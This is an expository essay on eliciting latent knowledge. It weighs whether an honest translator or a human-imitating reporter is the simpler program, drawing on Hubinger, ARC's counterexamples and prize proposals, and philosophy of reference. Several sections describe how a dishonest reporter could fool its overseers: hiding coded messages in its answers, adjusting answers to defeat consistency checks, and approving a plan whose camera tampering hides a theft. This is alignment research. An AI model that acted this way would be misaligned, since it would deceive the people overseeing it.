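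But this calculation includes a model of the owner in the simulator's length, and a capable predictor probably has one already. The simulator then only has to find that model, show it the video and read off the answer, which might take a few hundred bits. The pointer argument also makes the simulator shorter. If finding 10,000 concepts inside the predictor takes 200,000 bits, finding the one variable for what a person would say takes far fewer. The predictor already contains most of what a reporter needs, which makes the translation look short but makes imitation look even shorter. The translation can be as short as the simulator only if the model of the owner also helps to specify the translation.

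### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, examines whether it does. The essay came out of work with Christiano, and it considers a model that receives some input x and a question q in English. The model first builds a picture of the world from x and deduces what follows from it. Hubinger then compares two ways of finishing the job, and in simplified form his pseudocode comes to this:

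```
facts = deduce(world_model(x))

honest model:      answer = f_plus(q, facts)
mimicking model:   answer = f_minus(q, facts)
```

He calls f_plus the "honest embedding". It turns the question into a statement in the model's internal language, checks that statement against the deduced facts, and turns the result back into English. He calls f_minus the "mimicry embedding". It searches the deduced facts for one about how a human would answer q, and outputs that answer. f_minus treats the question as a string of characters to look up, and does not need to connect the word "diamond" with anything in the vault. f_plus corresponds to the direct translator and f_minus to the human simulator, except that f_minus takes its model of the human from the world model.

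Hubinger assumes that training finds the most probable model among those that fit the data perfectly, according to a *simplicity prior* that makes shorter models more probable. He measures complexity in bits, so that each extra bit halves a model's probability. Let W stand for the world model. The deduction step is the same in both programs and Hubinger takes it to be simple, so it drops out. The honest model then costs K(W) + K(f_plus | W) bits and the mimicking model costs K(W) + K(f_minus | W). The first term is the same in both, so the honest model is at least as probable as its rival exactly when

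K(f_plus | W) ≤ K(f_minus | W).

(Adding lengths in this way is only approximately right when computation is limited. Hubinger expects the error to be small, because the world model should be far more complex than either embedding.)

Without the world model W, f_plus is surely the longer of the two, since it has to contain a full map between the internal language and English. Hubinger's answer to whether having W would save all of those extra bits is "very plausibly yes". A world model that includes people has to include a great deal about how they use language. To predict when the owner will say "the diamond is there", for instance, it has to represent the sorts of situation in which she says so. The honest embedding could reuse this information and would then have to specify hardly any language of its own.

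Hubinger claims only that mimicry shouldn't have an advantage, and he adds that the honest model would need further help to come out ahead. Mimicry may still have a slight advantage, because "find the rule that connects her words to the facts and apply it" seems like a longer instruction than "find her answer". In his idealised setting, a gap of a hundred bits would be decisive, since it makes one model 2^100 times more probable than the other. But the choice of programming language can shift the comparison by that much, so when the gap is this narrow, we can't use description length to predict which reporter training will produce.

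Hubinger gives two cases in which having the world model would not make the honest embedding short. In one, the model represents people neuron by neuron and predicts what they say without a component for what their words mean, so f_plus has nothing it can easily read off. This objection is weaker if only length matters. A short program could show the simulated brain millions of scenes, record which ones it describes with the word "diamond", and work out a rule. However, the program would be extremely slow, and it would have to use only scenes in which the simulated person isn't fooled.

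The other case is harder to answer. Here the world model does represent how people get from facts to words, including their mistakes, because it can't predict what they will say without them. Suppose the owner always calls a certain kind of cut glass a diamond. The model of her will link that glass to the word "diamond", and the simplest way to reuse the model is to copy the link with everything else. An honest embedding built this way would repeat all her errors, and so behave just like the mimicry embedding. To do better, it has to separate what she means by "diamond" from the cases where she misapplies the word. Perhaps her own habits could settle this, because she would withdraw the word if a jeweller tested the stone in front of her. But then f_plus needs a general rule for which of her reactions count as corrections, and nobody has shown how long such a rule would be.

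The comparison also depends on each question having a single honest answer. A reader who commented on the essay objected that answering usually involves choosing *which* true thing to say. The best answer to a question about how to design a chair depends on what the asker cares about, and an embedding that chose well might have to do something very close to predicting a human. Christiano replied that a separate process, such as a debate about which answer is better, could make these choices, and the honest embedding would handle only the closed questions that came up along the way. That keeps the translation shorter but leaves part of the work to the separate process.

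### Making the translation pay for itself

After setting out the two exceptions, Hubinger assumes for the rest of the essay that the world model does *not* fully pay for the honest embedding, and he turns to a proposal of Christiano's for recovering the missing bits. The idea is that a model of how people talk and a map between language and the world contain much of the same information, so a training method could charge for it only once. In the simplest version, the prior generates a model in two steps:

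1. Choose both embeddings at random, together with all of the world model except the part that represents people.
2. Choose the human part at random, and keep trying until the two embeddings give the same answers on the training data.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could help. Suppose the human part of the world model takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and the rest takes 5,000,000, while the honest embedding takes 200,000 and the mimicry embedding 1,000. Under an ordinary simplicity prior, the mimicking model takes 6,001,000 bits and the honest one 6,200,000. Under the proposal, the first step takes 5,201,000 bits, because it has to specify both embeddings. Suppose also that only one human model in 2^200,000 produces speech that matches the honest embedding. The second step rules out all the others, which makes the right human model 2^200,000 times more probable and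 reduces the bits needed to specify it to 800,000. The total is 6,001,000 bits, the same as for the mimicking model.

Hubinger then finds several ways a dishonest model could exploit the same discount. A model can impose any condition on the second step, as long as it uses the bits needed to state it. A mimicking model could leave the entire world model to the second step and require it to be logically consistent, which also reduces the bits needed to specify the right world model. The honest model can add the same requirement, but the two discounts may overlap, and then the honest model can't recover all the bits it uses. A mimicking model could also impose an even stronger condition. If one half of each training input is predictable from the other half, it can require the world model to make that prediction. This might determine nearly everything about the world model, including how people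 use language, so requiring the embeddings to agree would save no more bits.

To block this last move, Hubinger has the prior check the condition on all possible inputs instead of on the training data. The honest and mimicking answers *should* differ on some of those inputs, since people don't understand everything, so the honest model requires agreement only where the simulated human ought to understand the question. This opens a loophole he calls "rocks for brains". The condition can save no more bits than it takes to specify the simplest human who meets it. A human who understands nothing meets it automatically and takes hardly any bits to specify, so the saving disappears. The second step may also favour humans who make the world simpler. Nobody in the training data lives for a million years, and working out how such a person would talk would be complicated, so a model of a human who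 always declines to live that long is simpler than an accurate one.

Hubinger considers the rocks-for-brains problem basically fatal to this version of the proposal, and the original version is still vulnerable to the attack that uses the training data. He suggests that the method require agreement on a large, fixed set of questions about basic facts, which people can be relied on to get right, instead of asking what the simulated human understands. He doesn't think it would be very hard to define "basic" briefly and without reference to a model of humans, but he doesn't give a definition in the essay.

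## The case that the translation is long and imitation is shorter

The pointer argument and Hubinger's comparison both rely on something the predictor may already contain, either variables close to human concepts or a model of how people connect words with facts. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor might offer so little help that the translation takes more bits than a full imitation of the person asking the questions. A training method that favours short reporters would then favour the human simulator.

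### The crossover

If the predictor were much stranger, the simulator's human model and inference procedure would stay the same. The simulator also needs directions for finding the video and the actions inside the predictor, but these should change little, because the predictor has to output the video anyway. But the direct translator's functions get longer as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to their length.

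Suppose, with invented numbers, that imitation costs 1,000,000 bits and the owner's questions involve 1,000 concepts.

| Bits to translate one concept | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

The two reporters are equally long at 1,000 bits per concept, which is only about 125 characters of plain text. The gaps in the other two rows are too large for the choice of programming language to explain.

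The translation gets longer when human concepts depend on the predictor's variables in irregular ways. A bigger predictor doesn't necessarily need a longer translation. For example, the loop that finds the diamond takes longer to run in a bigger space, but its code hardly changes. Christiano and colleagues usually describe the translation's growth in terms of the predictor's size, which makes it sound more inevitable than it is.

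Their example is a reporter that must output the number of people in a room, using a predictor that models the world in terms of physics. If the predictor models rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it models molecules, atoms or fields, the rule has to connect more layers and plausibly gets longer each time. They call this example not particularly realistic, and they concede that the growth can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But the argument in the invented example requires only 1,000 bits per concept, and a definition of "person" in terms of atoms would probably take far more than that.

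One response is to train a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model to answer well. If a reporter handled a single concept, imitation would be shorter only if that concept took more than a million bits to translate. Christiano and colleagues reply that it would still take that many if the predictor were strange enough. But this threshold is a thousand times higher than for a general reporter, and even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be valuable because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

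This response assumes that the simulator has to include its own model of the human. If it reuses the predictor's model, it is so short that the translator loses to it almost immediately. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable when the predictor and reporter are trained together, but they set it aside because preventing it wouldn't solve the problem. The reporter could still build a human model from scratch, and that could still be shorter than translating. So even if Hubinger's shared discount had worked, it would not have answered the growth argument.

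A reader of the ARC report objected that the simulated human should also become more complex as the predictor gets more computing power. In the later counterexamples, the bad reporter simulates people who have learned as much as they can with AI assistants, and more computing power for the predictor also means more for the assistants. The reply accepted this, but suggested that there may be a limit to how complex an understanding people can reach by doing science, and that assistants which share parameters with the predictor may contribute little that it doesn't already contain. The growth argument therefore works only if the translation grows faster than the best human understanding. That is possible, but the argument doesn't include a growth rate for either.

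### The diamond maximiser

The worry about translation is older than the SmartVault. In *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how to write a program with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A companion entry, *Diamond maximizer*, explains the choice of diamond, whose amount is just the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even such a simple goal is hard to give a program, the complexity of human values can't be the whole difficulty.

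A hand-written definition of diamond could fail in two ways. Physics might discover something beneath quarks, so that we don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of. Or we might know exactly what they consist of, but not how the program's model of the world represents them. A translation has to solve the second problem.

Yudkowsky illustrates how long the translation could be with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. Programs can make the same predictions in very different ways. One might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, you would have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling "diamond". Nobody has a general rule for extracting a diamond count from an arbitrary successful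 predictor. Diamond can be defined in one line, but the translation has no obvious limit on its length, because the predictor could be any program.

You could try to avoid this by fixing the representation in advance. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom carries the label 6. The agent can easily find diamonds by counting the 6s bonded to four other 6s. But our universe is quantum-mechanical. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe that contains the computer. Fixing the representation this way keeps the translation short but leaves the agent with a false model of the world.

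A more promising idea is to restrict the agent to a rich language of objects, causes and categories. The best explanation of the world might then already include diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844. An address for that category takes 20 bits. This is the pointer argument, but here the engineers try to make its assumption true. They will fail if the best explanation in the new language is a simulation of some other program that predicts in its own way.

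Commenters on the entry argue that the problem is an artefact of the toy goal, because nobody would define diamond by hand inside a fixed model of physics. They say a system would learn the word from experience and revise its understanding of the word as its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, and the SmartVault reporter avoids the problem because it learns from labelled examples. But a system that learns from people's answers can learn to predict those answers, so the human simulator replaces the original problem.

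### How a predictor's variables might differ from ours

New physics is the easiest mismatch to picture. The predictor might model the world as atoms where people think of solid objects and flowing liquids, or as strings where people use the standard model of particle physics. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental image but don't consider it very likely. They think it would be one of the easier cases if it did happen, because people could trace how the new structures give rise to the old ones, and a suitable penalty might pick out the right translation.

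Yudkowsky also expects trouble to come first from changes in how an agent computes things. A realistic agent wouldn't model an aeroplane atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing wings and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would change these representations whenever it found more efficient ones. Such a change could break a translation long before the agent discovered any new physics.

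The predictor's concepts can also be higher-level than human ones. A predictor might forecast the long-term future of a society using principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. It should still be good at predicting what individuals will say, and Christiano and colleagues see a risk that the reporter would rely on those predictions instead of working out what the principles imply about each person.

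Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours. The predictor might mix rules for how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy. Researchers who looked inside the language models of 2021 recognised some of the structures and couldn't make sense of many others. Christiano and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation in human terms. They also find it plausible that the models mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. This makes the messy case hard to assess, because researchers can't tell a concept that nobody has found from one that has no short translation.

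These mismatches may not have a common solution. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of differing difficulty. One group it describes concerns how finely a model divides up the world.

### The growth argument in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues describe a version of Conway's Game of Life precisely enough to compare the lengths of the human simulator and the direct translator. People in this world see only block counts, which they explain with objects such as D. They know, for example, that an E has size thirteen and moves in a straight line at twice the speed of a D. When objects collide, they turn into something "active", which grows and shrinks unpredictably and emits a D on 2 per cent of steps. The longest part of the human simulator is this list of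 behaviours, while the longest part of the direct translator is a function that gives the exact pattern of cells for each object.

If an E were enlarged to fill a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, writing out its pattern at one bit per cell would take a million bits, but people could still describe it by its size, direction and speed. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the translator's length to grow in proportion to the number of cells, and the human model's length to grow more slowly. They expect the same of running time, because the translator has to check every cell in the pattern while the simulated human works with coarser counts.

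The comparison of lengths has a gap, though, because writing a pattern out cell by cell may not be the shortest way to specify it. A short program could try every pattern in a square of that size and keep the ones that behave as people say an E does. If only one kind of pattern passes, the program has found the E without anyone writing it out. The search would take extremely long, but running time doesn't add to description length.

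Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar way to shorten a translation. Suppose the predictor thinks in terms of quarks. The reporter specifies a diamond as some rare arrangement of quarks, found in the earth's mantle, that is hard and sparkles, rather than defining it directly. It then looks for a function of the predictor's variables that fits what people already know about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to single out diamonds, so this could be shorter than the human simulator, which needs every fact people use. But the human simulator also fits what people know about diamonds, so the search has to exclude it, and Christiano and colleagues aren't sure there is a simple way to do this. A short recipe for the translation may exist, but the recipes people can write down lead to the wrong reporter.

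### Penalising slow reporters

If length alone may favour imitation, running time might not. The human simulator has to run inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator only has to look up the relevant variables. But looking things up can also be slow. Suppose a predictor has 10^13 variables and a question depends on a tenth of them. Reading each of these once takes 10^12 steps, so a simulator that needed only 10^10 would be a hundred times faster. (These numbers are illustrative.)

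However, the simulator's running time isn't fixed either, because it has to do the best inference it can from the video, which can be extremely hard. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and the translator can reuse that work. The bigger the predictor, the more work there is to reuse. A time penalty could therefore favor the translator if the training questions were slow to answer from the video and quick to answer from the predictor's inferences.

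Christiano and colleagues don't know how to collect enough such questions. An encrypted message, for example, makes inference very hard for the simulator, but the predictor probably can't decipher it either, and then the translator has nothing to look up. There might also be easier ways to speed up the simulator than switching to translation. They still find this approach much more hopeful than a penalty on length, and can't rule out that a clever dataset would make it work.

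A related idea uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes last. To answer whether the diamond is in the room, the translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes on the way to the video, while the simulator needs the video itself. So the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads, together with the reporter's own computation. (Without the second part, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.)

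Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the picture later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber took the diamond. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the picture will rip, because the owner's belief depends on it.

But the predictor can sometimes tell what the owner will believe before it can tell what will happen. A more competent robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and attempt the theft only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor can tell that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the owner will think it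 is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favor it, and the reporter will say "yes" even when the diamond has been stolen and the camera hides the theft.

This bad reporter still contains something close to a direct translator, since it also looks for arguments that the diamond really is safe. Christiano and colleagues hope that if a penalty forces a reporter to learn translation as one of its methods, people might be able to extract that part and discard the rest. They give this plan less than even odds of working.

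### Making the translator's bits count twice

A direct translator is specific to one predictor, like a dictionary for one language. It might answer the question about the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. But the human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way, so training could also penalize reporters that work with many predictors.

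The reasoning behind this is similar to the reasoning behind the discount that Hubinger examined. If you know how people think and how the predictor's variables correspond to human concepts, you know a lot about the predictor. The bits that describe the translation could then also help to specify the predictor.

A bad reporter can escape a penalty that only counts how many predictors it works with. It memorises the predictor it is meant to work with, answers nonsensically if given any other, and otherwise behaves as a human simulator, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising takes bits, so a penalty on total length counts heavily against this reporter if the predictor takes many bits to describe, but not if it takes few. For example, with invented numbers, the translator might take 2,000,000 bits and the simulator 1,000,000, as in the last row of the earlier table.

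| Length of predictor alone | Bits saved by knowing the translation | Predictor and translator | Predictor and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 5,500,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 100,000 | At most 100,000 | At least 2,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

The saving is large enough to favor honesty with the long predictor, but it can't be with the short one, because the translation can't save more bits than it takes to describe that predictor.

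A predictor can have a short description and still have an enormous number of variables. For example, a simulation of atoms can be described briefly because every atom obeys the same few laws. But to predict what happens in a vault, the simulation also has to include information about people, cameras and thieves, which takes a lot of bits. Christiano and colleagues reply that the human simulator describes people just as well as the translator does, so it saves as many bits on that part of the predictor. The translator would have to make up for its extra length by saving bits on everything else. They don't consider the question completely settled, and it seems to be a weak point in their case, because a predictor that contains enough information about the world to be dangerous is unlikely to be short.

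### Comparing answers across situations

The human simulator treats each video separately, so its answers may be inconsistent with one another. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault has, over a range of plans, a 1 per cent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the plans repeatedly access one location in memory. This can corrupt the camera, and the predictor accounts for this by giving tampering a 49 per cent chance when the plan includes this step. The owner can see the step but attaches no importance to it, so her estimate stays at 1 per cent.

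With these plans, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains each such video as the owner would, and she considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. Either one would explain the video, so the simulator reports tampering in about 25 per cent of all cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, and one report does not make the other less likely. An evaluator who compared many answers could notice the simulator's strange pattern and penalise it.

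A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It would start with the simulated human's answers, look for groups of facts likely to show suspicious correlations, and adjust its answers to cancel them. The right adjustments depend on where the owner's expectations are wrong, and finding that out from the full predictor could be slow. But a model only slightly better than the owner's might reveal the same errors. If the owner's model has size N, the better one 2N, and the predictor 10^12 × N, then running the better model a million times would still take only 1/500,000 of the work of reading through the predictor once.

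Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive. They suspect that a reporter can always find some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and we normally also need a preference for simple explanations. But cheating helps a bad reporter only if it is easier than translating. They leave open the possibility of a check that would be hard to fool and easy to pass honestly.

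### Proposals from the prize contest

Soon after publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. To win, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so ARC had to find a new counterexample for each winner.

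Many of the proposals try to reward information that the simulator ignores, such as the difference between two situations that produce identical videos. For example, you could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reflecting what had happened.

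Requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI system makes this harder. For example, the second system might have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. A bad reporter could pass by hiding a code in its choice of words, and restricting it to "yes" and "no" would prevent that. It could still hide the code in its answers about facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Evaluators could refuse irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether any tampering took place. The Alignment Research Center admits that such a code might be impractical in many cases, and that the counterexample needs an extra pessimistic assumption.

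Sam Marks proposed using continuity, by penalising a reporter whose answers change suddenly. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, putting a picture in front of the camera faster each time, until on the tenth attempt the movement falls entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the translator describes them in almost the same way. The simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", because the owner can no longer see the picture going up. The penalty should therefore favour the translator. But it requires a way to tell when two situations are close, and the predictor's internal state may not provide one. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what it believes, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers suddenly.

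Another family of proposals would train a series of reporters alongside a series of gradually improving predictors. Translation may be the shortest option for the first, simple predictor. Each later reporter then needs only a small update, which could take fewer bits than switching to imitation. Suppose an update takes 50,000 bits and a new human simulator takes 1,000,000. The reporter would then stay honest at every step, even if the final translator were much longer than the simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest.

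The hope fails if the predictor starts predicting in an entirely new way. In the Game of Life, it might start with gliders (the patterns that people call D) and later add a model of individual cells, with nothing in between. The new model may have little influence at first, but the translator needs a whole new set of functions for it. If those functions take 2,000,000 bits and a simulator of people takes 1,000,000, adding the simulator gives a shorter reporter. That reporter could be honest about what the predictor infers in the old way and imitate people about the rest. So this proposal depends on whether predictors improve gradually, which is easier to answer than how long the final translation would be.

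Most of these counterexamples assume that imitation is much simpler and faster than translation, so they shouldn't count as many independent reasons for pessimism. If that assumption is false for the predictors people actually build, most of the proposals survive, and an ordinary penalty on length might too. Christiano and colleagues' worst-case method shows only that failure is possible. They chose it because they fear that a training method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems surpass people. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

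In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. One direct translator in the group could then be enough, provided that training hadn't rewarded any of the others for raising false alarms. Several contestants suggested trusting the answers on which most reporters agree instead. If imitation is usually shorter, most reporters would be imitators, and this rule would reject the honest reporter's answer when it differed from theirs.

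## The case that no single translation is correct

Asking how long the translation is means assuming that something makes one translation correct. Some philosophers of language have argued that nothing does, even between two human languages. If the same is true between a predictor and its owner, the dispute over length may be about a single correct translation that doesn't exist.

### The rabbit and the permutation

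In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "attached rabbit part", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to decide which local phrase means "is the same as". If he translates that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", then "rabbit part" fits the answers just as well. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He was less sceptical about translating whole remarks tied to what anyone present can see, so the linguist can safely take "gavagai" as a remark that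 there is a rabbit about.

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion through logic. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he argued against the view that the world is independent of how anyone represents it and that we might be entirely wrong about it. That view requires a definite link between words and things, and Putnam argued that the truth of our sentences isn't enough to establish one.

An example with three objects shows why. Suppose a diamond is outside a room, and inside are a glass copy of it and a camera pointing at the copy. We can then give every word a new reference by replacing the diamond with the copy, the copy with the camera, and the camera with the diamond.

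| Expression | Usual reference | Reshuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | The diamond | The copy |
| "the copy" | The copy | The camera |
| "the camera" | The camera | The diamond |
| "is in the room" | The copy and the camera | The camera and the diamond |
| "points at" | The camera to the copy | The diamond to the camera |

"The diamond is in the room" was false and is still false, because "the diamond" now refers to the copy, and the copy isn't among the things that "is in the room" now applies to. "The camera points at the copy" is still true. Every other sentence built from these words also stays true or false as before, including sentences with "not", "some" and "every", because what the names refer to and what the predicates apply to have changed together.

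Putnam later extended the trick to other possible situations. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" to refer to cherries and trees in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, and he picked other references for the remaining situations. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is then true in exactly the situations where a cat is on a mat, so checking more situations doesn't reveal that the references have changed.

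A reshuffle this thorough is harmless to the SmartVault's owner, however, because two reporters that differ only in this way give the same answer to every question she could ask. She has a problem only when an interpretation preserves the truth values of the sentences she has checked but changes those of the others.

### Fitting an interpretation to the labels

Training checks only labelled sentences. Suppose developers had a guarantee that the reporter always translates, meaning that it matches each word with something in the predictor and reports whatever is true under those matches. Logicians call this truth *in a model*, and it is easy to achieve because the matches can be chosen to suit the sentences. Pairing "diamond" with the predictor's variable for eggs is acceptable if it makes the owner's labels come out true. A speaker would soon correct a human interpreter who misread them this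 badly, but the predictor does not correct the reporter. As before, any mistaken label counts against the intended matches.

More labels and a penalty on complexity should remove most of these interpretations, since few things in the world behave exactly alike. A reporter that is harder to rule out would build a new interpretation for every question. It would work out what the owner would say, then find an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes her answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true in some model, and logicians know how to construct one. If the predictor has enough parts to serve as the model's objects, this reporter satisfies the guarantee while giving exactly the same answers as the human simulator.

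Training is unlikely to produce it, because the second step is unnecessary and a penalty on length or running time would remove that step, leaving just the human simulator. But it shows that requiring the reporter to translate rules nothing out until somebody specifies which translations count.

Length alone can't identify the correct translation. The list of addresses in the pointer argument took 200,000 bits for 10,000 concepts, but a scrambled list of 10,000 addresses also takes 200,000 bits. Using labels to single out one list requires at least 200,000 labels, since each yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining lists. Anything that reduces this number has to come from outside the labels.

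### What could choose among the maps

The philosopher David Lewis, who named "Putnam's Paradox", replied that the world makes some interpretations better than others. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) describes his view as holding that classes of things are real, and that some are natural while others are arbitrary. Diamonds form a natural class, but after the reshuffle "is in the room" picked out an arbitrary one, containing the camera and the diamond. On this view, a word refers to the most natural class that fits how people use it.

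To use this in training, one has to write naturalness down as a penalty. The obvious candidate is description length, but that depends on the language. An arbitrary reshuffle of 1,000 objects takes about 8,500 bits to specify, so in our language the scrambled reference takes that many more bits to describe than the usual one. The difference is reversed in a language whose basic words already have the scrambled reference. Lewis claims that our language is objectively better, but that doesn't tell an engineer how to recognise such a language.

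Preferring interpretations that use the predictor's own variables directly is a short rule that may help. If those variables are natural, it excludes most interpretations that reshuffle them arbitrarily. Natural latents would be a more principled test. But a good predictor of people also has a natural variable for what the owner will say, so naturalness does little to exclude the human simulator, which reports that variable.

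The other common reply is that a variable's causal role fixes what it stands for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts the main proposals into two kinds of principle. On information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, as certain neurons in the visual system represent edges. On use principles, what a state represents depends on its effects on later processing and behaviour. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. Use principles work better for these but leave many indeterminacies, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

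The SmartVault shows why one would want both. Suppose the predictor has one variable, V, for whether the diamond is on its pedestal and another, W, for whether the owner will think so. The two always agree in training, so correlation with diamonds doesn't distinguish them. But their effects differ. If an engineer changes V inside the predictor, its forecast of a jeweller's test on the stone should change, whereas changing W should instead change its forecast of the owner's remarks.

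Putnam answered causal theories by saying that "causes" is just another word, so a reshuffle can reinterpret it along with the rest. This is a weak answer to the engineer. She doesn't need a sentence about causes to be true, because she can make the change and see what happens.

Identifying a concept by its causal role takes extra bits too. Ten hundred-character sentences about what diamonds do would take at most 8,000 bits, and a reporter that already had a model of the owner could get them from that model. However, the sentences use words like "scratches" and "glass", which also need matching, so the reporter has to match the whole vocabulary at once. Any symmetry in the resulting structure leaves a tie between possible matches. If two cameras play exactly the same role, it takes one more bit to say which is "camera A". In an extreme case, a model of the solar system with its labels removed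 could pass for an old-fashioned model of the atom. History can break such ties. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and developers could similarly record when each of the predictor's variables first appeared in training and which data produced it.

Some of the missing information may lie outside the predictor. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything inside their heads matches ours. If this is right, no function of the predictor's internal state alone can give the full content of its beliefs. Chalmers suggests supplying facts about the environment where available, and otherwise settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which lose little for most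 purposes.

### De Blanc's procedure

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an explicit method for choosing a map based on structure. It concerns an agent's goals rather than its answers. Suppose an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. One could avoid this by defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects that because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it.

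He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. He looks for a map φ that takes each new state to probabilities over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. The old goal U assigns a value to every old state, so the agent can value new states by applying φ and then U.

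A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, you should be able to translate into the old one, apply the action there, and translate back. The method therefore chooses the maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D measures how badly the second table approximates the first. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows his description in words.)

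De Blanc tries his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from ten random starting points finds several local optima. In the best one, the translation φ matches each end with the corresponding end and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc's observation that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state holds for the four old squares, which return to themselves at least 85 per cent of the time, but not for the new middle square, which does so only about 28 per cent of the time.

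This is some evidence against the view that there is no way to choose among the maps. The rule is short, takes the two models as input and contains no list of matches, so it is a candidate for the procedure that K(T|P, H) was supposed to measure. But maps can still tie. If the agent could see only "end" or "middle", and its one action moved it left or right at random, a map that swapped the two ends would score exactly as well as one that didn't.

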